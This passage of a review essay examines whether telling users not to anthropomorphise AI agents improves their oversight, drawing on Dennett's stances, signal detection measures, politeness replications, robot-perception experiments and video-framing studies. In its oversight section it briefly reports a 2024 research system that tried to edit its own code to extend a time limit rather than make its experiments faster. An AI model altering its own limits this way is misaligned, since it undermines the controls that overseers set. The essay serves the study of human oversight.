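# Whether telling users not to anthropomorphise AI agents changes how they oversee them

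## What oversight of an AI agent is, and how seeing a mind in it could matter

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, breaks it into steps and carries them out by acting on other systems, for example by running code, editing files, filling in web forms or sending messages. A chatbot mostly returns text, which a person can use or ignore, but an agent's actions take effect whether or not anybody has reviewed them. The people who deploy agents therefore usually want oversight, meaning that a person checks the agent's work and stops it when it goes wrong.

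People often describe agents as they would colleagues, saying that an agent "thought" a file was a duplicate, "wanted" to finish quickly or "forgot" an instruction. Many researchers and educators advise against this because they think it leads users to trust a machine more than its performance warrants. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) collect the usual proposals. Interfaces should disclose at the outset that the user is dealing with a machine, and documentation should say that a system "processes" a query rather than "understands" it. Courses should teach how the outputs are produced, and designers should leave out personas and emotional language that the task does not need. The researchers list weakened human oversight among the risks of human-like framing, but they acknowledge that few of the studies they reviewed manipulated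 the framing directly, so whether the advice improves oversight still needs to be tested.

### Anthropomorphism and the three stances

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo define anthropomorphism as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to the behaviour of nonhuman agents. With AI agents, what users think the system knows, wants or intends matters most. Freire and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphism, which is a person's interpretation, from anthropomorphic design, meaning the names, voices and first-person phrasing that a company builds into a product. Either can occur without the other. Viewers of a classic psychology film saw pursuit and fear in the movements of plain triangles and circles, so users may still anthropomorphise an agent that has only a bare command line.

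A more exact vocabulary comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how a person might predict the next move of a chess-playing computer, and distinguished three strategies, which he called stances. The physical stance works from the actual physical state of the machine and the laws of nature. The design stance works from what each part is for, on the assumption that every part does its job. The intentional stance treats the machine as having information and goals, and predicts whatever move would be most rational given both. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, give everyday equivalents: physics for the path of a kicked ball, design for a car that stops when the driver presses the brake, mental states for a thirsty friend who reaches for the water. (They also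 argue that people take the intentional stance by default, a claim with its own experimental literature.)

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to free disk space by clearing temporary files. The agent deletes a directory called "temp_series", which held the only copy of a month's temperature readings.

An explanation from the physical stance might be that a faulty memory module corrupted the file path, so the delete command reached the wrong place. Dennett held that only this stance can predict malfunction. He called a physical account of the chess computer's behaviour "a pointless and herculean labor", and the same would be true of the agent when no part has failed.

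Someone who takes the design stance explains the loss by the system's functions and settings. The language model generated a command that matched every directory whose name began with "temp", the permissions allowed deletion without confirmation, and no step compared the directory with the backups. They expect the same loss in any other directory whose name happens to match such a command, and they change the permissions.

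Someone who takes the intentional stance would say that the agent *believed* the directory held scrap files, *wanted* to free space, and acted sensibly given that belief. They expect that the agent would have left the directory alone if it had known about the readings, so they add a note to its instructions.

The design and intentional accounts of the same deletion can both be true, but they lead to different repairs. Dennett saw no inconsistency in moving between stances. One person might take the intentional stance when competing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. He also didn't think that taking the intentional stance commits anyone to saying the machine really has beliefs. When he applied the stance to imaginary aliens, he called it "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it carries over only the categories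 of rationality, perception and action, not human feelings or foibles.

Dennett valued the stance because it can yield predictions when a system is too complex for the other two. But those predictions rest on the assumptions that the machine is working as designed and that the design is optimal for its goal, and an overseer is looking for cases where one of these fails. A reviewer who assumes the agent acts sensibly may supply a sensible reason for the deletion and move on. This is probably the best theoretical argument for telling users not to anthropomorphise agents, but it isn't decisive, because the same stance also prompts reviewers to ask what information the agent had when it acted, which is a useful question.

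### Intelligence and experience

"Seeing a mind" in a system can mean different things. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults how capable ChatGPT was of each of twenty mental states. The ratings fell into two groups. One, which the researchers call intelligence, included reasoning, planning, memory, knowing and deciding. The other, experience, included happiness, fear, guilt, pleasure and hope. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants gave ChatGPT an average of about 59 for intelligence and about 12 for experience.

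An overseer can think that an agent plans well and keeps track of instructions but feels nothing, and most people seem to believe roughly this about chatbots. Reminding users that the agent has no feelings would then correct a belief that few of them hold strongly. A reminder that the agent does not reliably check for backups is about its competence, which people rate much higher than its capacity to feel, and misjudging that competence would directly affect how they review its work.

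### What overseeing an agent involves

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law require it. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision to someone else, or sending the system back for retraining or redesign. Under this definition, oversight succeeds to the extent that it prevents harm, which is a stricter standard than having a person present.

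How a person can oversee an agent depends largely on when they do it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory that tests agents, describes work before, during and after a run. Before the run, a user can steer the agent, for example by limiting which directories it may touch or requiring approval before any deletion. During the run, the user can watch and interrupt. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, and when its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A person watching the run could have caught that before the edit took effect. After the run, the user can audit the output and the record of how the agent produced it.

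Auditing is often difficult. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. In the deletion example, the delete command might be one line in a log of that length, and a reviewer who finds it afterwards can undo the damage only if there is a backup.

Escalation depends on the organisation as well as the reviewer. Someone must be authorised to halt the agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and the reviewer must know who that is. Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, enough observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. Beliefs about the agent's mind fall under knowledge. A message about anthropomorphism might improve that knowledge, but it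 cannot shorten the log, restore the files or authorise a junior employee to stop the run.

Finding errors is one part of oversight, and the easiest to count. Gaube and colleagues treat it as one of several forms of effective oversight. They consider it more demanding than taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, but less demanding than relying on the system appropriately, up to the point where person and machine together outperform either alone.

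### The chain that the advice assumes

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. The advice against anthropomorphism mostly addresses overreliance, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) counts among the main criticisms of human oversight: people lean on automated outputs and miss the erroneous or unfair ones. If the advice is to help, a sequence of effects has to hold:

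message → perception of the agent → reliance on its work → errors caught

The message may not change how users perceive an agent. Freire and colleagues note that users may keep responding to a system as if it were a person even when they know it is not. The message could also change how people answer a questionnaire without changing how they read an agent's log.

A change in how people perceive an AI agent may not affect how much they rely on it, or may affect it in an unexpected way. In an experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, participants rated ChatGPT's mental states and their trust in its advice. They also estimated the populations of countries, saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's, and could then change their answers, which gave a measure of actual reliance. People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious reported somewhat more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25,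 where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none), but they did not take more of it (a correlation of −0.10). Higher ratings for intelligence went with more advice-taking, and higher ratings for experience with slightly less. The experiment measured these beliefs without altering them, so it cannot show what would happen if a warning lowered them. It suggests that a warning about consciousness and a warning about competence would be different treatments, and that a survey of trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

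Relying less on advice may also not improve accuracy. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the advice was right only about as often as they were. Ignoring all the advice would have left them at 62.7%, so relying on it less would not have helped unless they could also tell which advice was wrong.

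A message might also improve oversight without changing how people see the agent. For example, a notice about machines could make people read more slowly and so catch more errors. An experiment that measures only errors could not distinguish this from an effect of seeing the agent as less human-like, and one that measures only perception could not show a benefit. Freire and colleagues similarly argue that an intervention should be judged by the specific harm or misconception it reduces, and that a fall in perceived human-likeness is not enough.

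### What counts as better review

Suppose that an agent takes 100 actions and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer flags 10 actions, of which 5 are real errors. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, here 5 out of 10, or 0.50. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, also 5 out of 10. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

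This reviewer's F1 is 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything. Flagging all 100 actions would give perfect recall, but a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of about 0.18.

One warning might make the reviewer more suspicious of everything the agent does, while another might teach the reviewer something about where this agent tends to fail.

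| Reviewer | Flags | Real errors flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 90 |
| Warning that raises caution | 28 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 72 |
| Warning that improves discrimination | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 88 |

Both warnings raise the number of errors caught from 5 to 8, but the suspicious reviewer also flags 20 sound actions, against 4 for the reviewer who has learned where to look. The warnings would look equally good in a study that reported only recall. In a study that reported only reliance, the worse warning might look better, because it reduces acceptance from 90 actions to 72 while the other hardly changes it.

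Signal detection theory, a standard framework in the psychology of perception, makes the difference precise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person tells wrong output from right, from the criterion, how much evidence of a problem the person needs before objecting. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of wrong actions flagged, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions flagged, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the example, d′ is 1.59 with no warning and 1.61 after the warning that raises caution, so that warning leads the reviewer to object on less evidence but barely changes how well they detect errors. After the warning that improves discrimination, d′ is 2.54.

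In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) produced a shift of this kind experimentally, using language models rather than people as overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, while the researchers varied how detailed the accompanying claims of checking were. The models caught nearly every planted error throughout, but as the claims grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement rates can hide such shifts in human studies too, and that the threshold should be reported separately.

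F1 is limited too, because it doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. The warning that raises caution catches three more errors but causes fifteen more false alarms, or five for each extra error caught. Despite the lower F1, that may be well worth it if the error is the deletion of irreplaceable data and a false alarm takes a minute to check, but probably not if each false alarm halts a long run.

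The right amount of caution also depends on how good the agent is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) presents a model of advice-taking in which a general tendency to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate. Lowering trust therefore does not always improve oversight, and a warning that makes people doubt a mostly reliable agent can make the combined work of person and agent worse.

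## Laboratory tests of whether people attribute minds automatically

If people attribute minds to machines automatically, telling them not to might change their questionnaire answers and little else. For about thirty years, psychologists have tested whether the attribution is automatic, mostly with desktop computers and robots. They disagree, partly because "automatic" can mean several different things.

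### Social behaviour without belief

The debate goes back to Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University. His *Computers Are Social Actors* (1992) reported that even people who know computers well judge them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. He called this anthropomorphism.

Nass's best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually give kinder answers when the person asking is the one being judged. Nass and his colleagues had students work with a computer that presented facts, tested the students on them and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who rated the computer on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5.

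In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly". They suggested that social cues such as words and turn-taking trigger habits people have learned with each other, which they follow without considering whether the habits fit. Nass and Moon reserved the word "anthropomorphism" for a "thoughtful, sincere belief" that an object has human characteristics. Their participants denied having any such belief, so Nass and Moon looked for another explanation of the behaviour.

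The dispute matters for warnings because a notice such as "this agent is not a person" is meant to change a belief. If Nass and Moon are right, users already agree with the notice but will still respond socially. The notice can correct a belief only if users do think, at some level, that the agent has a mind.

People's denials that they see human qualities in a machine are weak evidence of what they think. Zlotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, in *Model of dual anthropomorphism*, point out that people may be embarrassed to admit that they see such qualities, or may not notice that they do. Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, tested whether anthropomorphism can be mindless by varying whether a health website had a human-like agent and how interactive it was. Participants denied that the site was humanlike when asked directly, yet readily described it in personal terms such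 as "friendly" and "sociable", which Kim and Sundar took as evidence of mindless anthropomorphism. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies*, reply that participants may have thought carefully before calling a website friendly, in which case the measure doesn't isolate mindless responses.

Xu and his co-authors asked 834 people about 14 technologies, ranging from hardcover books to social robots. One group first listed the human-like features of each technology, such as a voice or a personality, and then judged how much pairs of technologies differed in trustworthiness and in the feeling of a social presence. The other group made the same comparisons before listing any features. The two groups' patterns of judgements were closely correlated (0.90 for trustworthiness and 0.94 for social presence). The researchers concluded that people must process the features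 mindlessly, since a prompt to reflect on them made so little difference. But the results would look the same if both groups had compared the technologies deliberately, using common knowledge about books and robots.

Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lee (2010) on how people respond to flattery from a computer. People with less attention to spare became more suspicious of the computer's feedback, whereas they should have accepted it more readily if the response were mindless. People who scored low on analytical thinking did respond more socially, but Lee considered her results equivocal.

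Many early experiments also did not compare how people treat computers with how they treat other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) note that studies that did have tended to find considerably weaker social behaviour towards computers.

### The politeness experiment repeated

Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves explained the social response by evolution. For most of human history only living things, mainly people, behaved socially, so human brains did not evolve a separate response to machines. If they are right, experience with machines should make no difference, and an experiment from the early 1990s should still produce the same result.

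Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* ("CASA" stands for "Computers Are Social Actors"), repeated the politeness experiment with the original scripts. Her 132 participants, recruited through Radboud University in the Netherlands, read 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer and took a 12-question test. The computer then told all of them that they had answered eight questions correctly and that it had itself performed extremely well. Afterwards, 74 participants rated the computer on the same machine and 58 rated it on an identical machine next door. Both groups gave it 5.7 out of 10.

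The original experiment had about ten people per group, and the difference between groups was roughly 1.6 standard deviations. Heyselaar planned her sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and she found a difference of −0.03 standard deviations. The 1994 team had also found that people who rated the computer on the same machine gave more uniform answers, which the team took as a sign of polite dishonesty. Heyselaar found no such difference in uniformity.

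She suggests that people respond socially to technology when it is new to them. The students of the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and assessed them was new. She points out that later researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to the voice assistant Alexa, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. In another study, people who talked to a chatbot for three weeks rated it lower on intimacy and likability over time.

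The explanation is plausible but untested. Heyselaar studied one familiar machine and did not vary how new the technology was. It is also easy to label the technologies in earlier studies as new or familiar to fit the explanation once the results are known, since it isn't obvious that a chatbot was less novel in 2003 than a talking navigation system was in 2005.

Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite in both conditions. People now assume that computers share data, so participants in the next room may have thought that the first computer would have access to their ratings. Her averages fit this explanation fairly well, because both groups gave about the same rating as the polite group in 1994. However, comparing ratings across thirty years and two countries is risky, and she did not ask participants what they assumed.

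Even so, the replication counts against the strong claim that everybody responds socially to any computer that gives social cues. If familiarity weakens the response, people who use agents every day may come to respond less socially to them, even without being told not to anthropomorphise.

### Choosing between two descriptions of a robot

Spatola and colleagues studied how quickly people choose a description that refers to mental states, which is closer to the intentional stance. Their four online experiments used sequences of three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. Each sequence had a mentalistic description, such as "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball", and a mechanistic one, such as "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements".

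In experiment 1, 79 people saw the photographs with one description, then read the other and pressed a key to switch to it or keep the first. When the mentalistic description came first, switching took about 155 milliseconds longer than keeping it, but when the mechanistic description came first, both choices took about the same time. Switching from mechanistic to mentalistic was also about 374 milliseconds faster than switching the other way.

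The researchers then tested whether this advantage depends on attention. In experiments 2 to 4, each with 72 people, participants saw both descriptions together and also had to remember a grid of black and white squares, which was simple on half the trials and complex on the rest. The researchers varied the timing of the memory task to load people's attention while they watched the robot, while they chose a description, or during both.

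| Experiment | When people held the grid in memory | Speed with the complex grid | Share of mentalistic choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | While watching and choosing | Mentalistic choices about 207 ms faster | No reliable change |
| 3 | Only while choosing | No reliable difference | No reliable change |
| 4 | Only while watching | Mentalistic choices about 403 ms faster | Slightly higher (p = .044) |

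With the simple grid, people chose mentalistic and mechanistic descriptions about equally fast. Spatola and colleagues conclude that people watching the robot interpret it in terms of mental states by default, and need spare attention to replace that interpretation with a mechanistic one. Once the first interpretation has formed, a memory task makes little difference.

The evidence for this account comes almost entirely from response times. People distracted by the complex grid chose the mentalistic description faster, but they chose it more often in only one experiment, by roughly five percentage points. In that experiment, a score combining speed with choice showed no reliable effect.

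The speed results have limits too. Participants in experiments 2 to 4 could not answer until the descriptions had been on screen for three seconds, so the response times don't measure people's immediate reactions. The conclusion that load matters early but not late relies on a comparison between separate groups of people, which the researchers did not test directly. And in experiment 3, where people could watch the robot undistracted, mentalistic choices were not faster overall, although a strong default should have made them faster.

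When people have time to decide, they do not especially favour mentalistic descriptions. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021), 353 people placed a slider between a mechanistic description (0) and a mentalistic one (100). The average was about 51 for scenes where the robot interacted with a person and about 31 for scenes where it was alone.

In the same study, people who enjoy effortful thinking gave slightly more mentalistic answers, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.26 for the two kinds of scene. The researchers had expected these people to be more willing to work out a mechanistic explanation, so the result casts doubt on the idea that people choose mentalistic descriptions because they take less effort.

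### Seeing intention in human movements

In 2008, the psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed that a fast process treats any action as intentional and a slower, effortful process can overrule it. If so, distraction should make people see more intentions in human behaviour. Experiments have found that people judge more actions to be intentional when they are under time pressure or have drunk alcohol. But time pressure can also cause anxiety, and alcohol affects many mental functions.

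In 2024, psychologists at Goldsmiths, University of London, published a cleaner test. Participants watched a video of a finger moving down onto a key and judged whether the person had pressed the key or a hidden mechanism had pulled the finger. The mechanism pulled the finger every time. Some participants had nothing to remember while they watched, and others held either one digit or six in memory.

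In the laboratory experiment, 42 people judged the movement to be intentional on 62.5% of trials. In an online version with 323 people, the figure was 61.1%. Both figures are reliably above half, so people leaned towards seeing intention. Memory load made no reliable difference in either experiment. Online, the share of "intentional" judgements was 59.1% with no load, 60.7% with one digit and 63.4% with six.

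The two teams' results mostly agree on what people decided, since load also had little effect on the share of mentalistic choices in Spatola and colleagues' robot experiments. The results seem to conflict because Spatola and colleagues also measured how quickly people decided, which the Goldsmiths team did not. The difference of about four percentage points in the online experiment is close to the one small shift found in the robot experiments. An effect of that size may well exist, but neither set of experiments establishes it.

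Another reason for caution is that the memory task may not have taxed online participants much. Those who had to remember six digits got 21.4 of 24 memory trials right, almost as many as those who had to remember one, and some may have written the digits down. The digits also occupied verbal memory, while the grids in the robot experiments occupied visual memory, which could matter more to someone watching a scene. Still, the finger experiments show that a bias towards seeing intention can exist without growing under distraction.

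### Effort and reflection

Pupils widen with mental effort, so measuring them is another way to test whether mentalistic descriptions come easily. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021) had people watch the robot iCub pretend to play solitaire. In one condition the robot reproduced a real person's varied head and eye movements, and in the other it repeated a single pattern. After each session, participants chose between mentalistic and mechanistic descriptions of other scenes while a camera recorded their pupils.

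The researchers did not find that people's pupils were wider when they chose mechanistic descriptions, as would be expected if people saw a mind by default and had to work to overrule that impression. Nine people who generally preferred mechanistic descriptions had wider pupils when their answer, mechanistic or mentalistic, matched the behaviour they had just watched. Twelve people who generally preferred mentalistic descriptions tended to have wider pupils when they chose those, the opposite of what would be expected if seeing a mind were the effortless default, but this tendency was not statistically reliable.

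Groups of nine and twelve are too small to support firm conclusions, but the study does show how much people differ. The mechanistic group averaged 28 on the 100-point scale and the mentalistic group 62. Among all 34 people in the analysis, the average was almost the same after the robot's machine-like behaviour (43.8) as after its human-like behaviour (43.4). When Marchesi and colleagues sorted each answer into one of two categories and looked only at the 21 people with a clear preference, answers did lean towards the behaviour just seen.

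In *Effects of Cognitive Load Variation on Anthropomorphism*, Rais, Kühnlenz and Kühnlenz had 32 people pass a Lego brick to a robot arm, in one condition while remembering an eight-digit number. In that condition, people who felt more mentally loaded also rated the arm as more sociable and more alive. They did not rate it higher on agency, the scale that concerns having beliefs and intentions and so comes closest to the intentional stance. These correlations between people's own ratings do not establish that remembering the number made anyone anthropomorphise the arm.

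Zlotowski and colleagues gave people a reason to reflect instead of distracting them. In their experiment, 40 students in Japan asked a robot called Robovie R2 five quiz questions. It got three right and two wrong. The robot reacted to its results with gestures and exclamations for half the students, and neutrally for the other half. After the quiz, the researchers told some students that they would have to explain their answers to a questionnaire, and told the others that their answers would be anonymous.

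The team expected two kinds of anthropomorphism. An implicit kind would arise quickly and show up in a reaction-time task, in which a picture of the robot flashed up before a silhouette of a human or an object. An explicit kind would come from reflection and show up in questionnaires. The team predicted that if participants expected to have to explain themselves, only the explicit kind would change, but this expectation had no reliable effect on either kind. The expressive reactions raised questionnaire ratings of the robot's human qualities from 3.1 to 3.7 on a 7-point scale but did not affect the reaction-time task.

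Zlotowski and colleagues proposed the dual model in the paper's title after seeing the results, to explain a pattern in them. Students who rated the robot as more human also rated its quiz performance higher, but only in the group that did not expect to explain their answers. They suggest that students in this group reported their implicit impression, while those in the other group replaced it with a considered one. This explanation needs to be tested in another experiment, because each group had only 20 students and the results supported neither of the original hypotheses.

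Students' ratings of the robot's quiz performance bear more directly on oversight. The expressive robot got 72.6 out of 100 and the neutral robot 63.9, although both gave the same answers, including the same two mistakes. The robot itself asked for the rating, so politeness may explain some of the difference.

### Four meanings of "automatic"

Psychologists call a mental process automatic when it is fast, effortless, unintended or uncontrollable. A process can have one of these properties without the others. Spatola and colleagues, for example, argue that people attribute minds quickly and by default, but expect them to be able to switch away from doing so.

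The evidence that people attribute minds automatically is strongest for speed. In several conditions, people chose mentalistic descriptions of a robot a fraction of a second faster than mechanistic ones. This difference appeared in experiment 1, where people had no memory task, but not in experiment 3 or on the simple-grid trials of experiments 2 and 4.

If attributing minds is effortless, people should keep doing it when their attention is elsewhere. The faster mentalistic choices under load fit this prediction, but the pupil measurements and the results from suspicious participants in Lee's flattery experiment do not. The finger experiments are compatible with an effortless process, because the bias was about as strong when people had to remember six digits as when they had none to remember. However, these experiments do not support the further claim that people need spare attention to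 overcome the bias.

Most of these experiments cannot show whether people attribute minds unintentionally, because the researchers asked participants to judge intentions or offered them a description in mental terms. The politeness experiment comes closer, since nobody asked participants to treat the computer socially, but its result did not replicate. The reaction-time task with Robovie also gave no sign that participants associated the robot with people unprompted.

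Nobody in these experiments was trying to avoid seeing a mind, so none of them directly tests whether the impression is uncontrollable. But participants often chose mechanistic descriptions, and their averages were around or below the middle of the scale. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot set the impression aside, at least when they give a considered answer.

People seem to have a tendency to quickly attribute minds to things that behave in certain ways, but they can still decide otherwise. The evidence does not support the idea that people who look at a machine inevitably conclude that it has a mind.

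### From robots to language-model agents

A humanoid robot has a face, eyes and arms, while an agent that edits files may present only text, which could weaken the tendency to see a mind in it. But Nass counted language, interactivity and autonomy among the cues that lead people to respond socially, and language-model agents offer all three more fully than a photograph of iCub does. The robot results therefore do not show whether people see a mind in an agent more or less readily than in a robot.

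The finger experiments are even less like overseeing an AI agent. Participants knew that the finger belonged to a person with intentions, and the only question was whether the person intended this movement. A user who reads an agent's log may doubt whether the agent has intentions at all.

The tasks also differ. Participants looked at a robot for a few seconds and then picked one of two prewritten descriptions, while a reviewer may spend an hour with a log and has to come up with an explanation alone. If the agent from the earlier example deleted the directory of temperature readings, most people could say that it "thought" the files were scrap, but far fewer could say that its command matched every directory whose name began with "temp". Users may therefore settle on a mentalistic explanation because they have no other, even if they would choose a mechanistic one when offered it.

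The exact percentages and millisecond figures probably won't carry over to AI agents. The difference between quick and considered responses is more likely to, because it concerns how people form judgements and does not depend on a robot's body. None of these experiments measured whether people catch errors.

### What this predicts for warnings

If Spatola and colleagues are right, observers quickly attribute a mind to an agent, then correct that impression when they have attention to spare. A warning gives them a reason to make the correction but no extra attention for it, so it should change considered judgements more easily than first impressions. Its effect should therefore be larger when people can stop and think, as they can when filling in a questionnaire, than when they have to respond to an agent while doing something else.

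The timing of a warning should also matter. In the robot experiments, distraction had an effect while people were watching the robot but not once they had formed an impression of it. A warning that people read before a run could influence how they interpret the agent's actions from the start, while one they read afterwards would have to change an existing interpretation. This may be why the prospect of explaining their answers had no effect on the students who hosted the quiz, who learned of it only after meeting the robot. Another possible explanation is that such instructions have little effect.

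If the prediction is right, the same warning could help someone who audits a finished run but do little for someone who approves commands one after another, particularly under the time pressure common in real supervision. Questionnaires would also be likely to overstate the warning's effect. A good test would warn half the participants, distract half of each group while they watch an agent work, and record both their quick decisions about its actions and their later descriptions of it. Experiments that show people short videos about language models cover only part of this, because they measure beliefs that people have had time to consider.

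## Experiments that tell people an AI is a machine

If people can set aside the impression that an AI has a mind when they have time to think, a short message about what a language model is should at least change their questionnaire answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 1,074 people. Participants watched short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The researchers then measured what participants believed about the models and, in the second experiment, how much they relied on one.

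### Three videos about the same technology

Each video ran for less than five minutes. All three had the same narrator, similar introductions and conclusions, and a passage on how models learn from large amounts of text. The machine video also explained next-word prediction, in which a model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, adds one of the most likely words to the text and repeats the process. The tool video listed uses, such as summarising text or preparing for an interview, and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". It showed the model as a robot, whereas the other two showed it as a labelled box.

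The researchers modelled the videos on Dennett's three stances. The machine video represents the physical stance, the tool video the design stance and the companion video the intentional stance. The machine video is a loose match, because explaining what each step of a program does is closer to the design stance.

The machine video also uses human terms. The narrator suggests that viewers "paid attention" to certain words when they completed a sentence about summer, then says that "attention", the mechanism that lets a language model use clues in its input, works similarly. "Paying attention" was one of the capacities that participants then rated.

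### What people believed afterwards

For the first experiment, in November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 US adults who knew little about AI and randomly assigned them to one of the videos or to no video. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how capable language models are of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering and feeling tired.

The companion video raised people's ratings of AI's mental capacities by roughly a third of a point, while the machine and tool videos barely changed them. The companion group averaged 2.76, compared with 2.44 for people who had watched no video. The no-video, machine and tool groups together averaged 2.40, which implies an average of about 2.38 for the machine and tool groups.

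Part of the explanation is that some ratings were already near the minimum. For emotional capacities, the companion group averaged 2.15 and the others 1.62, on a scale that starts at 1. But for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering, the companion group averaged 5.00 and the others 4.47. Those ratings could have fallen much further, yet a lesson on next-word prediction did not reduce them. Viewers may have seen no conflict between predicting words and reasoning, or may have already thought of reasoning as something machines do.

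The companion result may partly reflect video viewers repeating the lesson, since the instructions told them to answer from their prior experience and from what they had just learned. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, which suggests that viewers also drew their own conclusions.

Seeing more of a mind in the models did not go with trusting them more. The tool group reported the most trust in the models' output (4.77 out of 7) and the companion group the least (4.31). People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48), and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70).

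People who watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings of the models' capacities than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47). The two groups' average ratings were almost the same, so a message can make people more confident in a belief without changing it.

### Whether the videos changed reliance

The second experiment, in August 2025, involved 604 people and the same four conditions. Participants answered eight two-choice factual questions, and for each one read a response of about 100 words attributed to "Theta", a fictitious language model. The researchers or an earlier team had generated all the responses in advance with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two were right and coherent, two right but self-contradictory, two wrong but coherent, and two wrong and self-contradictory.

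One question was whether people can scuba dive at Port Royal, a sunken city off Jamaica. The right but contradictory response began with the correct answer, yes. It later included a claim that the Jamaican government had completely banned diving there, followed by a sentence about licensed companies that take divers to the site.

Chen and colleagues counted a participant as relying on Theta when the participant's answer matched Theta's. This happened 76% of the time with no video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video, differences that could easily be due to chance. The companion video again led participants to attribute more mental capacities to AI, but it did not measurably change their reliance on Theta.

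The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, though. People who rated language models higher on cognitive capacities agreed with Theta somewhat more often, while ratings of emotional capacities did not reliably predict agreement. Colombatto and colleagues had found a similar link between perceived intelligence and advice-taking. If the link in Chen and colleagues' data were causal, raising cognitive ratings by half a point, about as much as the companion video did in the first experiment, would raise agreement from about 76% to about 77%. Each group's margin of error was about five points in either direction.

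Using Theta also seems to have affected beliefs. Half the participants rated the models' capacities before the questions and half afterwards. In the companion group, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 from those who rated before and 5.41 from those who rated afterwards. In the tool group, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. These comparisons were exploratory, and there was no reliable change across all four groups together. Still, the drops are about as large as the companion video's effect on cognitive ratings in the first experiment, so seeing eight responses, half of them wrong, may have changed beliefs as much as watching a five-minute video.

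### Why the machine group's caution is not better error detection

Participants in every group agreed with the contradictory responses less often, but the drop was larger in the machine group. This is the most encouraging result for the advice against anthropomorphism.

| | Coherent responses | Contradictory responses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Theta, all groups | 85% | 62% |
| Agreement with Theta, machine group | 87% | 57% |
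| Correct final answers, all groups | 45% | 45% |
| Asked a follow-up question, all groups | 22% | 43% |
| Time per question, all groups | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

The averages for all groups include the machine group, so agreement with contradictory responses in the other three groups was about 64%. The difference in the size of the drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .004), and the researchers had specified the analysis in advance. They suggest that thinking of language models as machines might keep people vigilant and so more likely to detect unreliable output.

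The machine group may well have been more vigilant. GPT-4o wrote most of the contradictory responses, and the researchers asked it for contradictions that a careful reader would catch and someone skimming would miss. People who notice the contradiction but know nothing else about the subject can only guess, which moves agreement towards 50%. The machine group's agreement was the closest to 50%.

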